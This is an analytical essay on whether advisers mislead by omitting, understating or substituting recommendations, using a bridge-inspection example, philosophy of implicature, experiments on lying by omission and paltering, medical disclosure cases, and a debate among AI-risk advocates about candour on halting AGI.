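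Two owners may read the same report differently. One who compares the expected cost of £20m with the £2m cost of closing the road may find the missing recommendation as obvious as the gap in the teacher's letter, and infer that the engineer wants the road closed but would rather not say so. An owner who skips the figures will be reassured by the report. The engineer therefore needs some idea of who will read the report to judge whether leaving out the recommendation will mislead them.

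Grice describes two other ways a speaker can say less than the maxim requires without necessarily misleading anyone. First, the speaker may lack the evidence to say more. When someone planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and their companion answers, "Somewhere in the South of France", the listener can infer that the companion doesn't know the town. Similarly, an engineer may only be able to put the chance of collapse between 0.1% and 20%. Second, the speaker may opt out openly, for example by saying "my lips are sealed". An adviser who declares that they are abstaining from a recommendation also opts out in this way.

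The maxim also explains how an understated recommendation misleads. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), saying that a teacher believes some of her students will fail suggests that she doesn't expect all of them to. Similarly, "The owner may wish to consider closure" suggests that the engineer wouldn't go as far as saying "Close the bridge". The sentence is true, since an owner who should close a bridge should also consider closing it, but its weak wording misleads the owner.

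A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting what they said. If a motorist is low on petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, the motorist will assume it is open, unless the passer-by adds that they don't know whether it is. An engineer can do the same with one sentence, such as "I have not considered whether the bridge should close." The terms of the job can also cancel an implicature. If the owner hired a surveyor only to measure cracks, the owner can't infer anything about what to do from the lack of advice in the report.

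Grice was not sure what entitles people to assume that others are cooperating. He considered an unspoken contract, like the one between a stranded driver and a stranger who helps fix the car, but thought this was a poor account of quarrels and letter-writing. The contract explanation suits a bridge inspection rather well, because the owner and the engineer have an actual contract.

### Are deceptive omissions as bad as lies?

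Fallis (2018) argues in *Lying and omissions* that deceptive omissions, including half-truths, can be just as common, misleading and dangerous as outright lies. The earlier calculation supports the claim about danger, since a trusting owner leaves the bridge open, at an expected cost of £20m, whether the adviser omits the recommendation or writes "The bridge is sound".

In *The morality of deception*, Lycan sees a large and principled break between lying or misleading someone and merely not revealing something one knows. He accepts that silence can sometimes deceive, and that it can be wrong even when it doesn't. He also finds no good argument that a plain lie is worse, other things being equal, than deceiving someone by implicature. On both points he disagrees with a scale many people seem to have in mind, which runs from lying through misleading and concealing to merely not disclosing,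 with each step a little less deceptive and a little less wrong.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Fallis writes about omissions that deceive, while Lycan is more lenient only toward omissions that merely fail to reveal something. Both could condemn an engineer who counts on the owner to take silence to mean "no action needed". Lycan may even judge this engineer more harshly, since on his view of implicature, avoiding a false statement doesn't make the deception less wrong.

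Fallis and Mahon differ more clearly about an engineer whose silence leaves the owner ignorant but not mistaken. In other work that Mahon discusses, Fallis says that leaving someone ignorant is arguably ethically equivalent to deceiving them, because both manipulate what they know and therefore what they do. Mahon objects that this would make a passenger who hides a tumour from a stranger as blameworthy as a parent who hides it from a child.

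A practical reason to side with Lycan is that an owner who knows they don't know whether the bridge is safe can ask, wait or pay for a second opinion, whereas an owner who wrongly believes it safe has no reason to. But this reason doesn't apply when the engineer leaves out an option the owner has never heard of, such as the steel props, because the owner can't ask about it. For such options, Fallis seems right that ignorance can have the same effect as a false belief.

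### Would routine concealment defeat itself?

McMahon (1990), in *Openness*, offers a different argument against concealment, which doesn't depend on anyone forming a false belief. Suppose people who wanted a particular response from others routinely concealed facts they thought the others would consider relevant to the decision. The practice would become generally known, and then it would be difficult or impossible to get anyone to respond as one wished. McMahon takes the form of the argument from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's interpretation of Kant, on which a plan is unacceptable if it would stop working once everyone adopted it.

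The bridge figures give this some support. When half the engineers who find danger stay silent, sceptical owners close every bridge, so silence fails to keep a road open. But when fewer than about 26% of them stay silent, a careful owner still finds silence reassuring, so concealment can be fairly common and still work.

Stock analysts are a more awkward case, because they so rarely said "sell". Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that large traders adjusted for this, but small traders kept taking the ratings literally. McMahon's argument fails here because it assumes that routine concealment is generally known. Only people who had the means to study the concealment knew about it, and the rest lost money by continuing to trust the ratings.

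A defender could answer that the argument is about whether the plan would work if everyone followed it and everyone knew, not about what will happen. An analyst's inflated "hold" would not work under those conditions. This reply is fair, but it changes the conclusion. The argument then shows that a concealer depends on other people's honesty or ignorance, which is a good reason to object to concealment but no assurance that the practice will collapse.

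The argument doesn't rule out a practice of reporting only findings, which can pass McMahon's test provided that it is open. If every engineer left out recommendations and every owner knew it, owners would stop inferring anything from the omission and would still pay for the measurements, much as doctors pay for blood counts. The argument also doesn't apply to an engineer who doesn't care what the owner does, because that engineer isn't trying to get a response.

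### What people call a lie

Philosophers' definitions needn't match ordinary usage. In *Lying by Omission*, Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues (2021) ran five preregistered experiments to find out whether American adults count silence as lying. In the basic story, Mary and Bob own a painting supply shop. Mary asks Bob to tell her when lime-green paint is running low so that they can buy more. Bob doesn't want to buy more, and when he sees that stocks are low, he either says nothing or tells Mary that they have plenty.

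In the first experiment, 105 people judged whether Bob had lied. Of those who read that he gave false information, 92% said he had, compared with 58% of those who read that he said nothing. Chance could explain the 58% figure.

Some people may have imagined that Bob and Mary had an understanding under which his silence meant "we have enough". The second experiment, also with 105 people, therefore added a sentence in which Bob explicitly agreed or refused to be responsible for telling Mary. When he had agreed, 85% called his silence a lie, compared with 41% when he had refused.

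An adviser who takes a job has accepted responsibility for informing someone, so the 85% seems to be the relevant figure, but Chernak and colleagues call this experiment inconclusive. The agreement may have led people to treat Bob's silence as a signal, like the blank page that the owner and engineer agreed on. Or they may have thought Bob lied by making an agreement he never meant to keep. The second explanation wouldn't apply to an engineer who took the job in good faith and lost their nerve after finding the cracks.

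The third experiment tested whether a yes-or-no question had led people to say "lied" when they only meant to express disapproval. Another 105 people read the original story and could tick as many of four descriptions as they liked.

| Description of Bob | Bob said nothing | Bob gave false information |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld information | 96% | 58% |
| Told Mary they had enough | 2% | 81% |
| Lied | 6% | 83% |
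| Misled Mary | 25% | 79% |

When people could choose a better word, almost nobody said that a person who stayed silent had "lied". Raising the stakes did not clearly change how often people called silence lying. In a fourth experiment, with 210 people, 14% said that the silent Bob had lied when the paint had run low, and 25% said so when it had tested positive for toxins, a difference that could be due to chance. In a fifth, with 616 people and six different stories, 15% called silence lying and 87% called false statements lying.

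These results don't show that three-quarters of people would clear a silent engineer of misleading anyone. The story never mentions what Mary came to believe, so someone who thinks that misleading requires a false belief had no reason to tick "misled". Bob also sent no report, whereas an owner who receives 40 pages from an engineer has more reason than Mary to think that they have heard everything important. Chernak and colleagues did not give the list of descriptions to people who had read that Bob agreed to tell Mary, although that combination would show the most about advisers. Without it, the safest inference is only that accepting a duty to inform makes people judge silence much more harshly, whatever word they would choose for it.

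### Misleading with true statements

Advisers more often mislead with true statements, which psychologists call paltering, than say nothing at all. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone selling a car that has twice failed to start in the past year. When a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems, the seller replies that it drives very smoothly and that it started without trouble last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. An engineer could do the same by answering "Is the bridge safe?" with "Eleven of the twelve girders show no cracking."

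People find it easier to palter, or mislead with true statements, than to lie. In one experiment, 550 participants played a car seller and chose between telling the truth and giving a misleading reply. For some, the misleading reply was a lie with an 80% chance of making the sale. For others, it was a palter with only a 60% chance. Even so, 71% of those offered the palter chose it, compared with 55% of those offered the lie. Participants also rated the palter as more ethical, at 4.05 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.12 for the lie.

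Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, deceives almost as well as lying. Rogers and colleagues had 80 students each try to sell a piece of land to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development, which the buyer planned. When asked, some buyers admitted this, some claimed to be planning homes, and some paltered by saying that they had only ever developed residential property.

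After an honest answer, 92% of sellers believed that the buyer had commercial plans, compared with 8% after a palter and 3% after a lie. The lowest price that sellers would accept averaged $53.6m with honest buyers, $46.5m with palterers and $45.2m with liars. When the sellers learned the truth, they rated the honesty of honest buyers at 5.99 out of 7, palterers at 2.98 and liars at 2.32. The difference between palterers and liars could be due to chance.

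Palterers judge their own honesty more kindly than their counterparts do. In an online version with 98 pairs, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, while the sellers they dealt with rated it at 2.8. An adviser who checks a report by asking "Is every sentence true?" is therefore using the standard palterers apply to themselves, and the decision-maker is likely to use a different one.

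A further experiment found that people judge a palter more harshly when it answers a direct question, partly because they think the question creates an obligation. This matters for advisers because a commissioned report always answers a question. However, the experiments studied buyers and sellers, who expect to be on opposite sides, and included no paid advisers. An owner who has paid an engineer to be on their side would presumably be less forgiving.

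Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course, and 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations. That figure warrants more caution than the paper's other findings. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of where the paper's data came from, three of Francesca Gino's co-authors state that she was involved in collecting the survey data but not the experimental data. Harvard placed Gino on leave in June 2023 and asked for the retraction of four articles over concerns about data tampering. She denies wrongdoing.

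### Four questions

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about an adviser who has left out or weakened a recommendation.

1. Did the decision-maker have good reason to expect a recommendation?
2. Did the omission create or sustain a false belief?
3. Did the adviser foresee or intend this?
4. Did the adviser openly cancel the expectation?

The omission is deceptive if the answers to the first three questions are yes and the answer to the fourth is no. If there was no expectation, the adviser was just reticent. If there was no false belief, the adviser either kept a secret or tried to deceive and failed.

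The third question covers both intended and foreseen false beliefs, which philosophers often separate. On the traditional definition, an adviser deceives only if they intend the false belief. An adviser who foresees it but would rather it didn't happen is knowingly misleading, not deceiving. Chisholm and Feehan would call even an unforeseen false belief deception, which seems too broad, since it would include an engineer who never compared the costs. Including foresight is a compromise with some support in Grice, whose account of how a listener works out an implicature requires only that the speaker intend the listener to draw the conclusion or be "at least willing to allow" it. An engineer who knows that the owner will take the omission as reassurance, and sends the report anyway, is willing to allow that conclusion.

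These are the answers for the five versions of the bridge report. In each version, the owner hired the engineer to advise, trusts the report and can't do the calculations.

| Case | Recommendation expected? | Likely false belief | Foreseen? | Cancelled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Yes | Nothing needs doing | If the engineer knows how the owner reads reports | No |
| Understated | Yes | The danger is slight | Yes | No |
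| Closure left off the list | Yes | Nothing better than a weight limit is available | Yes | No |
| Second-best offered as best | Yes | The engineer thinks a weight limit is the right response | Yes | No |
| Declared abstention | Until the engineer declines | Usually none | Rarely arises | Yes |

Silence is the hardest to judge from outside, because whether it misleads depends so much on the reader. If the owner is a highways authority with its own engineers, the same report may create no false belief about the bridge. It could still create a smaller false belief about the engineer, because an authority that works out for itself that the road should close may wrongly suppose that the engineer saw no need to close it.

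A careful owner could work out that something is wrong with the advice in the understated report. Suppose that monitoring always removes 5% of the expected cost of a collapse and a weight limit always removes 70%. Monitoring is then never the cheapest of the four options, whatever the chance of collapse. If the chance is below 1%, monitoring costs more than it saves, and if it is 1% or higher, a weight limit is better than monitoring. But an owner able to do this calculation would hardly need the recommendation.

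The engineer who drops closure from the list and truthfully writes that a weight limit is the best of the three remaining options is paltering, which means using a true statement to mislead. Adding the sentence "I have not assessed closure" would prevent the false impression.

The engineer who presents the second-best option as the best does more than omit a recommendation. This engineer calls a weight limit the right response while believing that it isn't. That is a lie by the traditional definition, and we can condemn it without the four questions.

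Declaring an abstention avoids deception only if the owner sees the declaration and can tell what it covers. A disclaimer on page 38 doesn't cancel what an owner infers from a one-page summary. A disclaimer also doesn't help if the engineer then hints at an answer, like the breast surgeon who said they could "just give you information" and then suggested an operation. Even a plain abstention may make the owner wonder why the engineer mentioned closure at all, which is fine because the owner can ask. An engineer who writes "I make no recommendation about closure" on the first page doesn't deceive the owner, though an owner who paid for a recommendation may reasonably want a partial refund.

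## Is it honest to recommend a second-best option?

Suppose an engineer thinks a bridge should close, but expects the owner to refuse and thinks a weight limit is the safest measure he will accept. If she tells him that a weight limit is "the right response", she is lying. If she writes only "I recommend a weight limit", whether she is being honest depends partly on whether advice should be based on what the owner could do or on what he will do.

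### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have argued about a similar question since the 1970s. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published the best-known version in 1986, and *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung, 2019) retells it. A professor receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and the book will go unreviewed, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, the editor can ask someone less suitable.

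Actualists think Procrastinate should decline, because declining would turn out better than accepting. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains that both camps can agree he is able to write the review. They disagree about whether his future laziness affects what he ought to do now.

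Both answers have awkward results. Possibilists give Procrastinate a duty that will lead to the worst outcome if he acts on it. Actualists let him escape a duty by being lazy. They also have to say that a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today ought to kill someone today, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day.

One objection to possibilism concerns advice. Suppose Procrastinate asks a friend whether to agree to write a review, and she knows that he won't write it whatever she says. She should surely tell him to decline, which suggests that he ought to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman agrees that she should say this but rejects the inference. He argues that the friend should do the best she can, which is to get Procrastinate to decline, even though this means giving him false advice. Feldman compares her to someone directing a child who always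 does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, that person should tell him to turn left.

Actualism doesn't help the engineer defend her weight limit. Actualists judge an option by what would happen if it were taken, and if the owner closed the bridge, he would pay £2m and nobody would be hurt. His unwillingness to close it doesn't make closing it any worse, so actualists and possibilists agree that he ought to close it. The engineer can still argue, as Feldman does, that recommending a weight limit is the best thing for *her* to do because of the effects of her advice. But that doesn't make a weight limit the best thing for the owner to do.

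Actualists and possibilists would disagree if closing the bridge required both a barrier and a guard, and the owner would put up the barrier but not pay for the guard. Lorry drivers would then move the barrier at night and cross with full loads, which could be worse than imposing a weight limit. An actualist would therefore tell the owner to impose the limit, while a possibilist would tell him to close the bridge and hire the guard.

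Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but in a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they hold that Procrastinate ought to decline the invitation, and also that he ought to accept it and finish the review. He can't do both, but he can avoid doing anything wrong by saying yes and writing the review, because the reason for saying no was that he wouldn't write it. Which answer he needs depends on whether he is asking about the invitation alone or about the invitation and the writing together.

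Possibilists can reach a similar pair of answers by saying that Procrastinate has an unconditional duty to accept and write the review, and a conditional duty to decline if he isn't going to write it. So a friend could tell him, "Accept and write the review, but if you won't write it, decline", without settling the dispute between possibilists and actualists.

### Unlikely is not impossible

An engineer who leaves road closure out of her report may defend herself by saying that it wasn't feasible. She could mean that the owner has no legal power to close the road, in which case closure was never an option, or that he has the power but won't use it.

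In *Utopophobia*, Estlund (2014) argues that people often confuse being unlikely to do something with being unable to do it. He says the chance that he will dance like a chicken during a lecture is very close to zero, but dancing like a chicken isn't difficult. So people can have a duty to do something they almost certainly won't do, even if nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Estlund's first reply to the objection that people will never live up to some standard of justice is that he never said they would.

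Southwood notes in *The possibility of wildly unrealistic justice and the principle/proposal distinction* that many people think a principle of justice is invalid if there is no real chance anyone will ever meet its demands.

Estlund's argument gives the engineer limited support. He is defending standards for judging a society, and he grants that the likelihood of success matters when choosing a practical goal. He also warns that carrying out part of an ideal can make things worse, as the barrier without a guard does. So the engineer may consider the owner's stubbornness when she decides what to propose. But it doesn't change what her analysis supports, and she shouldn't write that closure is not feasible when she means that she expects the owner to refuse.

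### A dispute over AI policy

A similar argument broke out among people who worry that advanced AI could kill everyone. Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, Not Strategy*, accused many of them of hiding their beliefs. They said people kept telling them in private that stopping progress towards AGI (AI that can match people at most mental work) would be great but was infeasible, so they campaigned for milder policies and avoided mentioning a stop, because sounding extreme would reduce support for those policies.

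Leahy and Alfour's main example was responsible scaling policies, an early kind of safety framework, which is an AI developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a test shows danger. They objected that people who privately believed all progress towards AGI should stop endorsed these policies much more loudly than they expressed that belief. As a result, Leahy and Alfour wrote, people had told them many times that theirs was a minority view and that there was an acceptable way to continue. They argued that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever the intention.

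One commenter, Daniel, replied that people don't normally use the word "lying" this way. He thought that hiding one's beliefs like this was misleading and arguably dishonest, but not a lie. Daniel is right on the traditional definition of lying, which requires a statement the speaker believes to be false. However, hiding one's beliefs may still be deceptive, and Leahy and Alfour could replace "lying" with "misleading" throughout and keep most of their argument.

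Daniel's other reply was that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more achievable, as long as they don't misrepresent their preference for $20 elsewhere. This seems right for a campaigner. People expect campaigners to ask for what they can get, and anyone who hears "$15" can think of "$20" for themselves. But a government might hire an economist to find the best minimum wage. If her analysis supports $20 and she recommends $15 without explanation, the government will probably conclude that her analysis supports $15.

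The comparison also depends on what the campaigner says about $15. A campaigner who thinks it takes $20 to live on can honestly say "Raise it to $15", but not "$15 is enough to live on". Similarly, a person who wants AI development to stop can support a safety framework as an improvement on having none, but they mislead people about their own view if they present the framework as enough to make further development safe.

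Another commenter asked whether most of the accused held the view that Leahy and Alfour attributed to them. Some people may be silent about a stop because they don't want one, and the commenter worried that others would treat their disagreement as dishonesty. The accusation is hard to check because the evidence consists mostly of private conversations with people Leahy and Alfour don't name. Leahy and Alfour suggest that anyone who does want a stop could say so in public, but this doesn't help identify those who keep quiet because they disagree.

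Many people may also hold a view in between. Leahy and Alfour often describe the hidden belief as the view that progress would stop "in a saner world". Daniel points out that someone could believe this and still think safety frameworks are the better thing to advocate in the actual world. This is close to Estlund's distinction between a standard and a practical goal. Such a person has no secret plan to stop AI, but could still mislead people by letting them think the present situation is acceptable.

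A commenter who worked in animal advocacy said that Leahy and Alfour's position amounted to refusing to compromise, and doubted that other social movements would have made progress that way. But people can compromise without hiding anything. For example, a politician can give a speech about why a weak bill should be stronger, then vote for it.

Some of the disagreement is about whether candour works. Leahy and Alfour say that people should be honest even if they think honesty increases the chance of disaster. But they mostly argue that honesty doesn't increase it, because lying harms potential allies, encourages others to lie and makes it harder to coordinate. These are good reasons to doubt a plan to stay quiet, but they don't explain why someone should speak if the plan would work.

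The case for candour is stronger when someone asks a direct question. One commenter on the post recalled a US Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as having said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then turned to jobs, and Altman's answer was about jobs too. Another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman hadn't said what his worst fear was. Altman then said that he feared causing "significant harm to the world". The commenter called this a lie of omission, on the assumption that Altman's worst fear was extinction. Altman's first answer is easier to excuse because Blumenthal had brought up jobs himself, whereas the second was a vague answer to a specific question.

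### Does candour work?

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the dangers of advanced AI. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) argues that people who work on AI policy should say plainly what they think the main danger is. Soares doesn't think this requires being rude or pretending to be certain. He approves, for instance, of developers who say that all AI companies should ideally shut down, but that they themselves are building AI because they expect to do it better than their rivals. He objects when people who fear superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) talk only about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

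Soares's main evidence is the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his blunt book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most people they had a slight personal connection with also endorsed the book. Soares also reports that few of the famous people they emailed without an introduction replied, and that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment.

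This is decent evidence that blunt language doesn't put off every influential reader. It is much weaker evidence about policy, because someone can praise a book without supporting its proposals for governments. Seven is also a small sample, and Soares and Yudkowsky chose whom to ask.

Soares also describes a dinner with an elected official where Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians learn to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and that this could start within three years. The guests had badly misjudged what he was ready to hear.

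The evidence from legislation is harder to interpret. SB 1047 was a California bill that, as Soares describes it, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly weaker bill might have survived. Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. He concedes that both of them took the outcome as support for what they already thought, so it doesn't show who was right.

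Several people objected in the comments:

- A stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and it is unclear who would have switched to supporting it. Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, aimed directly at extinction. He remembered having said at the time that this would make it *less* likely to pass but would improve the public debate, though he allowed that this could be hindsight.
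- Politicians may have become more receptive almost entirely because AI became more capable. Soares thought this was part of the explanation, but said that officials were already surprisingly receptive in 2023 and that blunt speakers had helped to change their minds.
- A campaign to stop AI could do harm. One commenter, who put the risk of disaster nearer 25% than 90%, compared it to the Iranian leftists who said that the Shah's regime had to end, without knowing what would replace it.

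Unlike the others, the last objection is a reason not to hold the stronger view, or at least not to hold it without saying what kind of stop would be acceptable. An adviser who accepts this objection is not hiding a first choice. But another commenter replied that many people in this position do wish AI development would stop but leave that out, so outsiders hear only that stopping is naive. The first commenter agreed that this was an easy mistake to make and said he was trying to state the wish more consistently.

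### How silence can keep an option infeasible

When advisers call an option infeasible, they often mean that nobody important supports it in public. But other people may be keeping quiet because they also see nobody important supporting it.

Suppose a minister has ten advisers, and six of them privately favour banning a dangerous pesticide. Each of the six will speak up only if someone else does first, so none does. The minister hears no support for a ban and concludes that it is a fringe idea. If one of the six spoke anyway, the other five would follow, and the minister would learn that most of the advisers wanted a ban.

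Granovetter (1978) described this kind of behaviour using thresholds. A person's threshold for joining a riot is the proportion of the group they must see join before they will. People with a threshold of zero are "instigators", who will riot even if nobody else does. None of the minister's advisers has a threshold of zero, so none of them will act first.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used a similar idea to explain why revolutions surprise people. He calls it preference falsification when someone publicly expresses a preference that differs from the one they hold privately. In his model, each person has a private preference *x* somewhere between 0, the government's position, and 1, the opposition's. They choose which side *y* to support in public, and their payoff is

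V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

The first term is the benefit to their reputation, which grows as more people support the same side. The second is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as *y* gets closer to *x*. There is no term for the effect on who governs, because one person among millions can hardly change it.

Small differences in expectations can have very large effects. In one of Kuran's examples, everyone supports the government in public. If people come to expect the opposition to have less than 20% support, its support falls back to zero, but if they expect more than 20%, it rises to 100%. In another example, a fifth of the population completely agrees with the opposition, yet nobody says so.

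Kuran's examples include Iran, where the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure 16 months before he fell. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that it would succeed. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran makes a similar argument about Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could work.

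This gives Leahy and Alfour's complaint some force. An adviser who stays quiet because an option lacks support makes it look less supported to the next adviser, who may stay quiet too. The same pattern might also explain why, according to Soares, some members of Congress praised his book in private but none would endorse it publicly, although some of them may have praised it only to be polite.

But speaking first doesn't always work. Suppose that two of the six advisers will speak only after hearing one other person, and the other four only after hearing three. If one of the first two speaks anyway, the second joins in, but the other four stay quiet. Both have risked their reputations, and the minister still sees only two supporters. Kuran also gives an example in which no change in expectations, however large, could start a revolution. An outsider can't tell these groups apart until somebody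 speaks.

A successful bandwagon can also mislead the minister. If six advisers speak in favour of the ban and the four who oppose it decide it is safer to agree, the minister will see unanimous support for a ban that four of them privately reject. The minister would do better to ask all ten to write down their views before they hear anyone else's. This would show that six support the ban and four oppose it, without requiring anyone to go first.

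### Recommending both

An adviser who expects a client to refuse the best option can still recommend it, then say what to do if the client refuses. The engineer would write, "Close the bridge. If you will not close it, impose a weight limit." The owner then knows that her analysis supports closing the bridge, and he also has a second option he may accept.

This would also answer much of Leahy and Alfour's complaint. If someone writes, "Governments should stop AGI development, but if they won't, companies should adopt safety frameworks," politicians have no reason to think the writer considers the frameworks sufficient.

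However, the first half of the sentence can affect how people respond to the second. These invented figures show how the engineer's choice might turn out, using the earlier costs of £2m for closing the bridge, £7m for a weight limit and £20m for leaving it open.

| Advice | Owner closes | Owner imposes limit | Owner leaves it open | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight limit only | 0% | 90% | 10% | £8.3m |
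| Closure only | 30% | 0% | 70% | £14.6m |
| Both, and the owner still trusts her | 20% | 70% | 10% | £7.3m |
| Both, and the owner decides she is an alarmist | 20% | 50% | 30% | £9.9m |

If the bridge's owner still trusts the adviser, recommending both closure and a fallback gives the best result. Offering the fallback makes him a little less likely to close the bridge, because it gives him a respectable way to refuse, but it also makes him much less likely to do nothing. Recommending closure alone would be better only if he were more than about 71% likely to agree to it.

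If she loses his trust, she would have done better to mention only the weight limit. With a 20% chance that he closes the bridge, recommending both closure and a limit is worth it as long as the chance that he imposes a limit stays above about 62%.

The two-part recommendation therefore works best when the owner can judge the weight limit on its merits. The engineer is more likely to lose influence when the owner has to take her word for it or can easily hire someone more agreeable. The recommendation can also increase her influence, because a weight limit may seem moderate next to closure. A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post made a similar point about the "radical flank effect", in which a radical demand makes a milder one easier to accept. Nobody in the AI dispute measured how often either effect occurs, so confident claims about what politicians will tolerate deserve some suspicion.

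Even when leaving out the recommendation to close the bridge would produce a better result, the owner has a reasonable complaint. He hired the engineer to find out what the bridge needed, and she decided he couldn't cope with the answer. If he finds out, he will wonder what else she has softened. He may start to read every weight limit as a hint that the bridge should be closed, including the ones she means literally.

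An adviser can reduce the risk of sounding like an alarmist without hiding her view. If she says, "I recommend a weight limit as the safest measure I think you will accept," the owner learns that she knows of something safer and can ask what it is. Soares suggests telling a senator what one believes, adding that he needn't agree, and offering to work together where interests overlap. This is courteous and honest, but the senator still needs to hear what the second-best policy is.

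A campaigner who wants a $20 minimum wage doesn't have to say so on every leaflet for $15, as long as they have said it publicly and will say it again when asked. The engineer has less freedom. Her client may read only one report, so she should put both recommendations in it.

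## When must professionals state the action their findings imply?

Whether an engineer must tell a bridge's owner to close it depends partly on her profession's rules. Doctors, lawyers, government auditors, engineers and investment advisers all have duties to speak up. Most of these duties cover risks, options or conflicts of interest, and an adviser can often meet them without recommending anything. Of these professionals, only US government auditors have an explicit rule to recommend an action when their findings support one.

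### Medicine

The UK Supreme Court case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned a small, diabetic woman expecting a large baby. Diabetic women have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, had a policy of not mentioning this risk because she thought most women would then ask for a caesarean, against their own interests. Complications during the birth left the baby severely disabled, and the mother sued.

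The court found for the mother. It held that a doctor must take reasonable care to tell a patient about the material risks of a recommended treatment and about any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably care about it, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would. The second part comes from *Rogers v Whitaker*, an Australian case in which a patient who was already blind in one eye had an operation that risked blinding the other.

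Under an older rule, the Bolam test, a doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supported what she did. The court kept this test for diagnosis and treatment but rejected it for deciding which risks to disclose. It reasoned that medical training doesn't determine how much a doctor tells her patients, so the test would excuse doctors who simply had less respect for a patient's right to choose.

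The duty applies even if the patient asks nothing. As the court pointed out, the patients who know least about a risk are the least able to ask about it. Similarly, a bridge owner who has never heard of steel props can't ask about them.

A doctor needn't discuss risks with someone who has made it clear they would rather not know, or with an unconscious patient who needs urgent treatment. She may also withhold a risk if she reasonably thinks that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health. But she may not withhold it to stop the patient from making what she considers a bad choice, as Dr McLellan did.

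It is less clear whether a doctor must say which option is best. The court quoted General Medical Council guidance that says only that a doctor "may recommend a particular option". But the court also said it was Dr McLellan's responsibility to explain why she thought one option was medically preferable, after making sure that the patient knew the arguments for and against each. Read literally, this obliges a doctor who has a preference to state it. However, Dr McLellan was accused of withholding a risk, not her opinion. A doctor who sets out every reasonable option with its risks, then declines to recommend one, has probably done what *Montgomery* requires.

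The mother also had to show that the missing information would have changed her decision. The best evidence came from Dr McLellan, who testified that a patient told of the risk would no doubt have requested a caesarean. An adviser who leaves something out because it would change the decision will struggle to argue later that including it would have made no difference.

The UK Supreme Court held in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) that doctors decide which alternative treatments are reasonable, under the Bolam test. *Montgomery* had left this open. Neil McCulloch went into hospital with chest pains. A cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, did not offer him an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died the day after he left hospital. Some experts would have prescribed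 the drug, but a responsible body of medical opinion supported Dr Labinjoh's decision, so the court held that she had no duty to mention the drug.

The court illustrated the rule with a condition that has ten possible treatments, of which a doctor judges only four reasonable. If responsible medical opinion supports her in ruling out the other six, she needn't mention them. She must tell the patient about all four reasonable ones, including the three she doesn't recommend, and about having no treatment if that is reasonable too.

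Under the full judgment (Incorporated Council of Law Reporting, 2024), the doctor needn't mention one of the six treatments even if she knows that other responsible doctors would consider it reasonable. The family's barrister objected that the patient might want that treatment and would never learn that it existed. The court replied that a wider duty would overwhelm patients with information, make the law hard to follow, and force doctors to describe treatments they think unsuitable.

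The last of these reasons is weaker than the others. Dr Labinjoh didn't consider draining the fluid around McCulloch's heart a reasonable option, but she had talked to him about it and advised against it. Although he had already heard of the procedure, their conversation suggests that it isn't very hard for a doctor to mention an option she rejects. The argument about overload is stronger, since a patient who hears about ten treatments may understand none of them.

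If these rules applied to bridges, an engineer could leave closing the bridge off her list because responsible engineers agreed that it was unsuitable, but not because she expected the owner to dislike it.

The patients in both British cases lacked information about treatment, but Rena Truman, in California, wasn't told why she should follow a recommendation. Her family doctor, Claude Thomas, saw her often between 1964 and 1969 but never performed a smear test for cervical cancer, and she died of the disease at 30. He testified that he had repeatedly told her she needed the test, though his records don't mention it, and that she sometimes refused because of the cost. "We are not enforcers, we are advisors," he said. He had not told her what the test was for or that going without it could be fatal.

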